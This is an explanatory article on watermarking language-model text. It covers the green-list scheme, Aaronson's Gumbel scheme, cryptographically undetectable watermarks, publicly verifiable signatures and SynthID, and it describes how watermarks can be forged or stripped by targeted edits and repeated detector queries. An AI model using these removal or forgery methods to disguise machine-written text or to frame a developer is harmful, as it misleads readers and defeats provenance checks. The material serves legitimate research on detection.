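# Ian Miers's Statistical Watermark and Cryptographic Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models

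## How does the watermark that Ian Miers co-authored work?

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A program designed to detect the pattern can identify text that came from the model. This could help catch bots on social media and essays that students did not write, and keep machine-written text out of the data that developers collect to train new models.

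*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, January 2023) describes a watermark that a developer can add to an existing model without retraining it. Google DeepMind has used a similar method, SynthID, to mark text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Simons (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic based its watermark for Claude on SynthID.

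Ian Miers, one of the 2023 paper's six authors, is a cryptographer and assistant professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. His web page lists watermarks for model-written text among his research subjects, along with private payments, the work behind the cryptocurrency Zcash. The paper lists John Kirchenbauer and Jonas Geiping as equal contributors. Kirchenbauer was a doctoral student at Maryland and Geiping a postdoctoral researcher there, according to the university's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*. The other authors are the doctoral student Yuxin Wen and the professors Jonathan Katz and Tom Goldstein.

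### Tokens, entropy and keys

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. The softmax operation turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different texts, and somebody who controls the draw can bias it slightly to create a watermark.

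How far the watermark can shift the model's word choices depends on the entropy, meaning how much real choice the model has at a step or over a passage. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", the model assigns almost all the probability to "dog". Kirchenbauer and colleagues use that sentence and a stock line of computer code as examples of low entropy. A person and a model would complete them the same way, so the result offers little evidence of which one wrote it, and forcing a different word would only spoil the text.

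The scheme also needs choices that look random but that a detector can repeat later. A hash function provides these by turning any input into an arbitrary-looking number that is always the same for the same input. When a random number generator uses that number as its starting value (the "seed"), it produces the same sequence every time. A pseudorandom function adds a secret key, a long random number. Anyone who has the key can compute the function, but its outputs look random to everyone else.

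### The green list

For each new token the program does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text so far and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It hashes the previous token and seeds a random number generator with the result.
3. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. It adds a fixed amount δ (delta) to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
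5. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The split changes at every step because the previous token changes. A word that is green after "the" may well be red after "a", so there is no fixed list of favoured words for a reader to spot.

Softmax exponentiates scores, so adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If two tokens each have probability 0.50 and only one is green, the green token's probability rises to 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or 0.88. If both have the same colour, nothing changes. If a red token has probability 0.99 and its only rival is green, the red token's probability falls only to 0.93. The boost therefore has a large effect where several words would fit and a small effect where only one would, though it shifts the model's output distribution wherever there is a choice.

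Kirchenbauer and colleagues develop this "soft" rule from a simpler "hard" one, which forbids red tokens altogether. The hard rule makes detection very easy because, with half the vocabulary red, an ordinary writer has a 1 in 2^T chance of avoiding every red token for T tokens in a row, or 1 in 4,096 for 12 tokens. But it damages the text, because the model cannot write "Barack Obama" whenever "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack".

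### Counting green tokens

The detector does not need the model. It splits the text into tokens, hashes each token's predecessor, rebuilds the green list for that position and checks whether the token is on it. Someone who writes without knowledge of the lists will hit green with about a fraction γ of their tokens, whatever their style. The detector measures how far the actual count lies above that expectation:

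z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

The paper opens with an example, a watermarked passage of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25. By chance, 9 of them would be green on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, but the passage has 28. Dividing the surplus of 19 by 2.6 gives a z of about 7.3 (Kirchenbauer and colleagues print 7.4), and they put the probability of such a count by chance at 6 in 100 trillion. That figure comes from the bell curve, which is inaccurate this far from the mean for so short a text. The exact binomial probability is nearer 5 in 100 billion, which is several hundred times larger but still far too small to matter in practice.

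The detector flags a text as watermarked when z exceeds a threshold, usually 4 in the paper. Under a normal distribution, text written without knowledge of the lists exceeds this threshold with a probability of 3 in 100,000. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, exceeding it requires at least 129 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. A platform that checked a million human texts would still flag about 30 of them, so the right threshold depends on how many texts someone checks and how much harm a false accusation does.

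The calculation treats each token as an independent trial, but repeated phrases break that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green after "Barack" every time, so a human-written article that repeats the name often enough will have an inflated count of green tokens. The paper proposes counting each repeated pair only once. This also helps detect real watermarks, since repeated phrases tend to have low entropy and dilute the signal.

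The formula does not include δ, so a developer can boost green tokens strongly in essays and weakly in code, or change the boost from one month to the next, and the same detector still works.

### How well it worked

The main experiment used OPT-1.3B, an openly available language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cut the endings off news-like web texts and had the model write new endings of about 200 tokens from the remaining text. With γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a detection threshold of z = 4, the detector flagged 98.4% of 507 watermarked texts and none of the original human endings.

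Finding no false positives is only weak evidence that the true rate is as low as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, only about one in 67 runs of 500 human texts would contain a false positive, so the experiment could not have distinguished it from a rate ten times higher. The support for the low rate comes from the arithmetic of the test, and the experimental results are merely consistent with it. The paper also reports these results slightly inconsistently. Its text says there were no false positives in the tabulated runs, while a caption allows for at most one in any run.

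The detection rate depends heavily on the boost. These are the shares of watermarked texts found at z = 4 with ordinary random sampling, from about 500 texts for each setting:

| Boost δ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 100% |

A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the text more from what the model would have written. Setting δ = 2 is a compromise. A developer who cared more about quality would use a smaller δ, and would then have to either miss more watermarked texts or require longer ones for detection.

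When Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy, the detector found the watermark in all 375 that remained. Two of the misses show why low entropy is a problem. In one, the prompt came from a local sports report about a team that had "copped a few floggings", and the model continued it with the article's exact next sentences, which it had evidently memorised. At nearly every step one token had almost all the probability, so the boost to green tokens could not displace it, and the green count came out slightly below chance, at z = −1.1. In the other, the prompt was an ice hockey item full of dates and time zones, and the model filled in the same template with new numbers. That left enough choice to raise z to 2.4, which was still below the detection threshold. By contrast, a watermarked passage about the Bee Gees reached 12.7.

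### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem makes the link between entropy and detection exact. It uses a measure that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduce under the name spike entropy. If the model gives the tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the spike entropy is

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ)

where m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. The division shrinks large probabilities and barely touches small ones. S is therefore close to 1 when the probability is spread over many tokens, and falls to 1 / (1 + m) when a single token has all of it. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.76 and the lowest possible value is 0.57.

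Write α for e^δ. If the spike entropy averages at least S* over a text of T tokens, then

expected green count ≥ γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ) · T · S*

The proof considers one token at a time. If token k is on the green list and the rest of the lists are filled at random, k's boosted probability is α·pₖ divided by the total weight of all tokens, and that total depends on which other tokens are green. This expression is convex in the other tokens' probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality, its average over all the ways of filling the lists is at least as large as it would be if the other tokens shared the remaining probability equally. The equal-shares case is easy to compute, and adding it up over all tokens gives the bound.

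With the experiment's settings, the factor in front of T is 0.88. The texts had an average spike entropy of 0.807, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The measured average was 159.5. When only one next token is possible, spike entropy falls to 0.57, and the bound drops to 0.88 times 0.57, or 0.50, which is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The memorised sports report had a spike entropy of 0.58, almost exactly at this minimum.

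Kirchenbauer and colleagues also bound the variance of the count, and from the two bounds they estimate a detection rate of 98.6%, close to the observed 98.4%. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate assumes a text of average entropy and uses the pessimistic count of 142. With the measured count of 159.5, the estimated miss rate for such a text is about 5 in 10 million. The real misses came from texts with entropy well below average, which this calculation leaves out.

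### A statistical guarantee with cryptographic parts

The guarantee is that text written without knowledge of the lists will rarely contain a large surplus of green tokens, while watermarked text with enough entropy usually will. The theorem does not cover whether an outsider could notice the watermark. It also assumes truly random lists, but the real program uses pseudorandom ones.

The scheme uses cryptography in its private mode. The developer chooses a secret key and computes each list by applying a pseudorandom function, such as one built from the standard cipher AES, to the last h tokens. Without the key, nobody can work out the lists directly or run the detector. The label "statistical" therefore fits the Maryland paper's proofs better than the scheme's components. The paper gives no cryptographic guarantee, which would be a proof that anyone who can efficiently tell watermarked output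 from ordinary output could also break the pseudorandom function. It includes only informal remarks that the hard rule would be easy to discover, because some word pairs never appear however strongly a user prompts for them, and that a soft rule with a small δ and a long window of previous tokens would be harder to tell apart from the model's natural tendencies.

An attacker can work around the secret key because the tilt towards green remains in the text. With enough output, the attacker can tabulate which tokens follow which and work out which ones are favoured without learning the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that building a full table by querying the detector takes as many tokens as the vocabulary size raised to the power h + 1, where h is the window, the number of previous tokens that determine each green list. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of one, that is 2.5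 billion tokens, though a useful part of the table would take far fewer. With a window of two, the full table takes 125 trillion. Longer windows are safer against this attack, but each edited word then changes more of the green lists after it. For the simple version of private mode, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of two or three.

Another defence in the paper is to keep several keys, arranged so that every token is green under exactly half of them, and pick one at random for each text. The bias toward green tokens cancels out when averaged over many texts, but it remains within each text because the whole text uses one key.

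## Can a watermark leave the model's output distribution unchanged?

The green-list watermark cannot do this, even on average over all possible keys. Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10. The program colours each one green or red with equal chance and boosts green tokens by δ = 2. Four colourings are equally likely:

| Likelier token | Rarer token | New probability of the likelier token |
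|---|---|---|
| green | green | 0.90 |
| red | red | 0.90 |
| green | red | 0.985 |
| red | green | 0.55 |

The average is 0.83. The likelier token's probability can fall further than it can rise, so the boosts do not cancel. This example contradicts *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023), which states that averaging the green-list rule over keys gives back the original distribution. Averaging removes the preference for particular words but leaves rare words too common.

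A program can hide a watermark in the random numbers it uses to draw each token. If it computes these numbers from a secret key, it can leave the model's probabilities unchanged, and a detector with the key can later check whether the text follows the numbers. Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free if, for every prompt, the probability of each response, averaged over all keys, equals its probability under the unwatermarked model. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) formally defines this property for one response at a time.

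### Aaronson's scheme

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, devised a watermark of this kind while working at OpenAI in 2022. His lecture that November, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, describes the simplest case, in which several tokens are equally likely. The program computes a pseudorandom number for each token and picks the token with the largest number, which looks like a fair draw to anyone without the key.

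Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme, so other researchers published the general rule. The scheme is often called the Gumbel scheme, after a standard method of random sampling. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson says that Google's SynthID derives from this scheme and that Claude's watermark derives from SynthID.

For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model to get a probability pᵢ for every token i.
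2. It feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, which gives a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token.
3. It writes the token with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

The exponent reduces the values of unlikely tokens the most, because raising a number below 1 to a high power shrinks it. In the example above, if the likelier token has r = 0.5, its value is 0.5^(1/0.9), or about 0.46. The rarer token's r is raised to the tenth power, so it must be above 0.926 for that token to be chosen.

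With this exponent, token i wins with probability exactly pᵢ. Let wᵢ = rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). Since rᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, wᵢ falls below any given x in that range with probability x^pᵢ, so its density at x is pᵢ·x^(pᵢ − 1). If wᵢ equals x, token i wins when every other token's value is below x. The other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − pᵢ, so this happens with probability x^(1 − pᵢ). Multiplying the density by this probability gives pᵢ for every x, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 also gives pᵢ.

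The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up the scores ln(1/(1 − r)), which are large when r is close to 1. In text written without the key, r is uniform, and each score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text the winners tend to have high r. If the chosen token had probability p, its r falls below x with probability x^(1/p), a result that Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, credits to Fernandez and colleagues. For p = 0.5 this is x², the distribution of the larger of two uniform numbers, and the mean score is

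∫₀¹ 2x · ln(1/(1 − x)) dx = 1.5

A chosen token with probability 0.1 has an average score of 2.9, while one with probability 0.9 averages only 1.07. As with the green list, the signal comes from the steps where several tokens were plausible.

If every token in a 64-token watermarked text had probability 0.5, the expected total would be 96, compared with 64 for ordinary text. The standard deviation for ordinary text is 8, so 96 is four standard deviations above the mean. The chance of ordinary text reaching a total that high is about 2 in 10,000. A bell curve would give 3 in 100,000, which is too low because these scores have a longer tail. Fernandez and colleagues give the exact distribution. They also ran a million tests on Wikipedia text and found that detectors using the bell curve raised more false alarms than predicted in theory, for both Aaronson's scheme and the green list.

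The amount of text a detector needs depends on the test as well as the watermark. Aaronson proved that a length of order 1/H² is enough, where H is the average entropy per token, so halving the entropy quadruples the bound. Lattimore replaced the logarithmic score with one of roughly 1/√(1 − r), up to a cap, which gives more weight to values of r very close to 1. When the model repeatedly chooses between a likely token and a rare one with probability p, the required length then grows as 1/p, apart from logarithmic factors, while Aaronson's bound grows roughly as 1/p². These are proved bounds, so the gain on real text could be smaller.

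Leaving the probabilities unchanged also seems to preserve quality. Fernandez and colleagues ran six tests of mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, with watermarks that used a window of one previous token. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.5 points without a watermark, 20.5 with Aaronson's scheme and 19.1 with a green list. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 32.6, 32.7 and 32.2, respectively. These tests score each answer separately, so they would not show whether a model kept giving the same answer.

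### When the same context recurs

Once the developer fixes the key, Aaronson's scheme has no randomness left. The same window of previous tokens always produces the same numbers, so if the model's probabilities are also the same, the program chooses the same token.

This can cause loops within one response. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues asked the small model Alpaca-7B for 20 titles for a paper on watermarking. With a window of one token, the response degenerated into repetition. According to *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), a longer window recurs less often but, as with the green list, makes the watermark less robust to edits.

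An outsider can easily test for recurrence across responses. Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times to answer "heads" or "tails", and the unwatermarked model gives each answer half the time. The same tokens precede the answer every time, so Aaronson's scheme produces the same answer all hundred times. Without the watermark, the probability of this would be 1 in 2^99. The outsider learns that something has replaced the usual randomness, but learns nothing about the key.

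The lecture's claim that users would see no detectable difference therefore needs a condition. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) states that the watermarked and original distributions are indistinguishable only as long as no window-length run of tokens appears in two outputs. Stock phrases often repeat across ordinary users' outputs, and a tester can force a repeat.

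Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the dependence on context by generating a long random sequence in advance and sharing it with the detector. Each response starts at a random point in the sequence and uses one entry per token, with Aaronson's selection rule. The detector slides the text along the sequence, finds the best alignment and compares it with the best alignments for fresh random sequences. A single response is distortion-free up to n tokens, where n is the length of the sequence. But two responses to the same prompt are identical if they start at the same point. With n = 256, about 20 requests give an even chance that this happens. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that these correlations are not noticeable in practice even at n = 256, while Christ and colleagues call them noticeable. Both can be right, since a casual user rarely sends the same prompt 20 times but a tester would.

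### What "undetectable" means

Christ and colleagues ask for a watermark that such a tester could not notice either. Their definitions use a security parameter λ (lambda), which is roughly the length of the secret key in bits. A program is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of λ. A probability is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than one over every power of λ, so a modestly longer key makes it extremely small.

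A watermark is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. The program may send as many prompts as it has time for and choose each one after reading the earlier responses. It may also query the original model, and only the key is hidden from it. An undetectable watermark therefore can't change the quality of the output in a way that an efficient test would detect, because that test could be used to tell the two models apart.

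Soundness means that for any text fixed independently of the key, however strange or repetitive, the probability that the detector flags it is negligible. The basic green-list test does not meet this condition. Fernandez and colleagues found an ordinary Wikipedia article, full of repeated line breaks, to which that test assigned a 1 in 10^21 probability of arising by chance.

Completeness means that the detector almost always recognises an unedited watermarked response, provided the response has enough empirical entropy. Empirical entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text it produced. Ten successive choices at probability 0.5 add up to 10 bits, while a token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.014. The condition has to apply to the actual response because a model's average entropy can be misleading. Christ and colleagues give the example of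 a model that nearly always returns an empty response and occasionally an enormous random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, yet almost none of its responses have enough entropy to carry a watermark.

### How Christ, Gunn and Zamir build one

The construction first turns the text into bits. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to number them all. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the combined probability of all tokens whose code continues with a 1, given the bits so far. From then on the program makes only two-way choices:

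1. It draws the opening bits with true randomness and adds up their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ, it stores the opening as a label, r.
3. For each later bit, it feeds the key, the label and the bit's position into a pseudorandom function to get a number u between 0 and 1.
4. It writes 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise writes 0.

If the model assigns probability 0.7 to a 1, a uniform u falls at or below 0.7 exactly 70% of the time, so each bit keeps its correct probability. The label extends this to many responses. As long as the label is new, the pseudorandom function receives new inputs, and its outputs look like fresh random numbers. Labels rarely repeat, because a given opening with λ bits of empirical entropy comes up with probability at most 2^−λ. After t − 1 earlier responses, the next one repeats one of their labels with probability at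 most (t − 1)·2^−λ. For λ = 128 and a trillion responses, this bound is about 3 in 10^27.

Aaronson's window has a fixed number of tokens, which may contain almost no entropy. Christ and colleagues' scheme instead waits until the entropy it has measured reaches a threshold, λ. If a tester asks for a fixed sentence or a single coin flip, the total never reaches λ and the program adds no watermark. If the threshold is too low, the problem returns. A slide talk by Christ and colleagues gives an example in which the opening has 40 bits of entropy. At that setting, about a million responses to one prompt could well include a repeated label.

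The detector runs without being given the endpoint of the opening, so it tries every possible one. For each endpoint, it recomputes u for all later bits and scores each bit as ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is a 0. Ordinary text averages 1 per bit. A watermarked bit to which the model gave probability p scores ln(1/p) plus a random amount that averages 1, so a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 averages 1.69. The detector flags the text if, for any endpoint, the total over the remaining n bits exceeds n + λ√n.

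Soundness follows because every bit position has its own pseudorandom number. A repeated phrase is scored against different numbers each time, so repetition cannot inflate the score as it does with a green list. Christ and colleagues show that each candidate opening causes a false alarm with probability at most (4/5)^λ, or about 4 in 10 trillion for λ = 128. Trying all the openings multiplies this bound by the length of the text in bits.

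In the basic version, the detector needs the opening of the text. In a second version, each time the text has accumulated enough new entropy, the latest block becomes the label for the next. The detector can then work from any excerpt that contains two complete blocks, but it has to try many more combinations of starting and ending points, and the proof requires twice as much entropy.

### What the guarantee requires

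The proof of undetectability relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers know how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. Any efficient way to spot the watermark without the key would also break the pseudorandom function, which is a cryptographic guarantee the green-list paper lacks. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

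Some such assumption is unavoidable because an outsider with unlimited computing power could collect a moderate number of responses, run the detector with every possible key and see whether one key flags far too many of them. Christ and colleagues prove that this attack works against any sound watermark that marks a reasonable share of responses. Encryption with short keys has the same weakness, and both are safe in practice because trying 2^128 keys is infeasible.

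"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that no undetectable scheme can mark text with too little entropy. A response with 10 bits of empirical entropy appears about once in 1,024 attempts. A tester can therefore send the same prompt many thousands of times, count how often each such response appears, and notice if the watermark has made some more or less common.

Their scheme needs more entropy than this argument requires. Over a response of L bits, random variation in the score is about √L, and the watermark's signal must be well above that. With the constants in the proof, the response must have at least 5.8·λ·√L bits of empirical entropy. Entropy grows roughly in proportion to length, so a long enough text will meet this requirement. At λ = 128, with 17 bits per token and an average of 2 bits of entropy per token, the theorem applies only to responses of at least about 2.3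 million tokens.

Much of that length comes from using the same λ to set the key size, the entropy of the opening and the detection threshold. A developer could keep a long key and lower the threshold, which would make shorter texts detectable but also raise the false-alarm rate. A more compact encoding would also help, because bits the model can predict with certainty add noise to the score but no signal.

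Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme whose entropy requirement, 6λ bits, does not grow with the response's length. If a response has enough entropy, the program regenerates the whole response until the pseudorandom function, applied to it, returns a string of b zeros. The detector checks for these zeros, so it wrongly flags an ordinary text with probability 1 in 2^b. Lowering this false-alarm rate takes more computation. A rate of 1 in 1,024 requires about 1,024 attempts per watermarked response, and a rate of one in a billion requires about a billion. Christ and colleagues left open whether an efficient scheme can combine soundness with an entropy requirement that does not depend on length.

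The four schemes differ in how much they keep unchanged and for how long:

| Scheme | What stays unchanged | For how many queries | Under what assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | No guarantee; probabilities shift wherever there is a choice | None | None |
| Gumbel scheme | The probability of each token | Until a context window recurs, within a response or across responses | The pseudorandom function is secure |
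| Shared random sequence | The distribution of a response of up to n tokens | One | The shared sequence is truly random |
| Undetectable watermark | Everything an efficient test can measure | As many as an efficient tester can send, with any prompts | One-way functions exist |

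## Who can check for the watermark, and can the detector be public?

In Aaronson's scheme and in Christ, Gunn and Zamir's, the detector needs the same secret key that the program used to mark the text, which makes it hard to let outsiders check for the mark. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues give two good reasons why outsiders may want to check in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. Someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send the summary to the model's developer. And if a developer ends up in court over an inappropriate text, the court should not have to ask that developer whether the text carries its mark.

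The green-list paper describes both public and private detection. In the public mode, the hash function and random number generator are open, so anyone can rebuild the lists and count green tokens. In the private mode, the lists depend on a secret key, so outsiders have to send their texts to the developer's API to have them checked.

### What a published key gives away

Anyone who can rebuild the green lists can also write text that passes the test, either by choosing green synonyms by hand or by adding the boost δ to another model's scores. A forger could falsely attribute a harmful text to a developer, or spread so much falsely marked text that nobody trusts the detector.

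The lists also help someone who wants to remove the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, written under the hard rule. An editor who knows the lists can choose each replacement so that it is red and also turns the next token red. After 200 such edits, z is still 6.3, and it takes about 219 to bring z below the threshold of 4. Without the lists, each edit produces only one red token on average, so getting below the threshold takes about 437 edits.

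Keeping the key behind an API makes both attacks harder, but an attacker can still change a text one word at a time, resubmit it after each change, and keep the changes that lower the score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore say a developer with a public API must watch for users who submit many slight variants of one text.

If the key to Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark became public, the watermark would no longer be undetectable, since anyone could run the detector. Anyone could also forge the watermark. The quality of the text would stay the same, because the program would still choose words exactly as before, and a reader who didn't use the key would notice no difference.

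*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer marks text with two keys and publishes only one. Anyone can run the public test, and the developer can run a stricter private test with both keys. In attacks on watermarked open-weight models, the private test caught most of the forgeries that had passed the public one. Access to the public detector gave attackers little extra help in removing the mark. But catching most forgeries is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee, and an outsider who suspects a forgery still has to rely on the developer's answer.

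Another approach makes the developer prove that it ran the detector correctly. *DHMark* (2026) describes one such system, PVMark, which keeps the key secret and uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. This would help the court, but the patient would still have to hand over the medical summary.

### How many previous tokens to hash

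A developer who keeps the green-list key private also has to choose the window length h. A longer window hides the rule better but makes each edit more damaging to the watermark. With h = 5, changing one token redraws the lists for the next five. If those five were all green and γ = 0.5, an average of 2.5 of them turn red, compared with 0.5 for a window of one. An edit does less damage under the soft rule because some of the tokens were already red. If 80% were green, as in the paper's main experiment, an edit with h = 5 adds an average of 1.5 red tokens among the next five.

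Kirchenbauer and colleagues also give a more complicated rule that allows a long window without this penalty. A candidate token's colour depends on the candidate itself and just one of the h tokens before it. The program hashes the candidate with each of those h tokens and uses the pair with the smallest hash. It tries candidates from most to least likely and accepts the first green one. If no candidate within δ of the top score is green, it writes the most likely token, even though that token is red.

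Changing a token now affects each of the next h colours with a probability of only 1/h, so it redraws one colour on average, however long the window is. Counting the edited token itself, an edit adds about one red token. The rule is also harder for an attacker to work out, because any of the h tokens in the window could have decided the colour.

### A signature hidden in the text

In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key to compute a string of bits, called the signature, from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that message, but only the holder of the secret key can sign a new message.

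Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature in the model's own words:

1. The model writes an opening block of text as usual.
2. The program hashes this block and signs the hash with the secret key.
3. It adds redundant bits with an error-correcting code, so that a detector can recover the signature even if a few bits are wrong. It then masks the result with a second hash of the opening, which makes the bits look random.
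4. The model writes another block, and the program hashes it to a single bit. If this equals the next bit of the masked signature, the program keeps the block. If not, the model writes the block again until it matches.
5. The program repeats step 4 for every remaining bit.

The error correction handles low-entropy passages. After "Tyrannosaurus", a model will almost always write "Rex". If that block hashes to the wrong bit, resampling until it hashes to the right one could take a very long time, so the program stops after a set number of attempts, keeps the best one and relies on the error-correcting code to fix the error.

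The detector hashes the blocks to read the bits back, removes the mask, corrects the errors and checks the signature against the opening. This takes only the public key. If the signature's starting position is unknown, the detector tries each position in turn.

Discarding half of the model's attempts barely distorts its output if there is enough entropy. The hash divides all the blocks the model might write into two groups, and if no single block is very likely, each group has close to half of the total probability. The masked bit then picks a group as if by a coin toss, and the model draws a block from that group. Together, these two steps are almost the same as drawing from all the blocks. If every possible block has a probability below one in a million, the chance that a group's share differs from 50% by more than 0.25 percentage points is less than 1 in 100,000.

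Fairoze and colleagues used much smaller blocks of 16 or 32 characters, only a few words, so their splits would have been less even. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to grade 250 completions from the open model Mistral 7B for each setting. Every method, including unwatermarked text, averaged between 27 and 40 points out of 100. Scores varied so widely within each method that the test would reveal only a large loss of quality.

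The embedded signature was 328 bits long, or 360 with enough redundancy to correct two errors. Embedding it took about 1,000 tokens of text with 16-character blocks and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks. Fairoze and colleagues made room for it by preventing the model from ending its answer early, which a commercial chatbot could hardly do. Since 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words, many of a chatbot's answers would be too short to hold the signature. A green-list watermark still provides weak evidence in a short text.

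The program also discards a lot of text. With one bit per block, the model needs two attempts per block on average. With two bits, it needs four attempts per block but half as many blocks. Either way, with 16-character blocks, it writes about 10,500 characters to embed 328 bits. Generation was slower than without a watermark, but about twice as fast as the same team's implementation of Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme. Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for that scheme, but the detector did not have to search for the start of the signature in this test.

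The proof of unforgeability shows that, without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a text that passes unless it shares a run of tokens as long as the opening block with a genuine output. But the signature covers only the opening, and everything needed to compute the hashes is public. A forger can therefore copy a genuine opening, extract its signature, and resample new blocks about any subject until they encode the same bits. The definition does not count this as a forgery because the forger copied the opening, so the proof offers very little protection when the opening is only 16 characters long. A developer could require a longer opening, but the text would then have to be longer too.

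### Allowing edits while preventing forgery

An ordinary signature becomes invalid if anyone changes the message at all, whereas a useful watermark should survive light editing. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, construct an undetectable watermark that reconciles these aims. It adds two guarantees:

- **Unforgeability:** an efficient attacker who has seen any number of marked outputs cannot produce a text that the detector flags but that is far from all of them. In the public version, the attacker also has the verification key.
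- **Recoverability:** when the detector flags an edited text, it also returns the passage of model output from which the text came.

The soundness condition in Christ, Gunn and Zamir's work is weaker because it covers only text written independently of the key, so it does not protect against someone who studies marked outputs and imitates them. Recoverability would help with borderline cases. For example, a teacher could compare a student's essay with the passage the model wrote and judge whether the student used the model in a permitted way.

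The construction relies on a property-preserving hash, a short summary of a text that can be used to check whether another text is close to it. Each block of the output carries a summary of the block before it, signed by the developer. The detector checks that the signature is genuine and that the previous block is close to the text that was summarized. A forger has to either forge an ordinary signature on a new summary or reuse an old summary and find a very different text that the hash wrongly matches to it. Lin and colleagues prove that either would break the underlying cryptography. The chain protects every block but the last, so in a long text a forger has much less freedom than in Fairoze and colleagues' scheme.

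Two passages count as close here only if few bits differ position by position, so the scheme tolerates substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which shift all the later text. A copied passage must also line up with the original blocks for the guarantees to hold. The signature is longer too, because it includes a summary whose size is a fixed fraction of the block. The secret-key version tolerates changes to a constant share of the bits, but in the public-key version, which anyone can check, the tolerable share shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows.

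### How SynthID and Claude mark text

The large companies have so far chosen secret keys and detectors that they control. Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, replaces Aaronson's single contest between tokens with a tournament. The program draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them up. A secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a string of pseudorandom bits for each token, one bit per round. In each pair, the candidate with the higher bit for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The program writes the final winner.

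Raschka (2026) illustrates the bits with a sentence about the weather, which continues "cold and". The last column shows the effect of three rounds:

| Word | Model's probability | Bits for rounds 1 to 3 | Probability with this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.82 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.08 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.08 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.02 |

If the words with a 1 have a total probability of G, a round multiplies each of their probabilities by 2 − G and every other word's probability by 1 − G. In the first round, "grey" and "cloudy" have 1s, so G is 0.55 and the probability of "grey" rises from 0.50 to 0.50 × 1.45, or 0.725. The program can apply this formula instead of drawing a huge number of candidates.

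A different key would favour different words. Averaged over all keys, each candidate in the tournament is equally likely to win, so the winner has the same distribution as a single draw from the model. A program with the key detects the watermark by recomputing the bits and counting the 1s. With the key in the table, the chosen word averages 1.82 of them, compared with 1.5 for a word drawn ordinarily.

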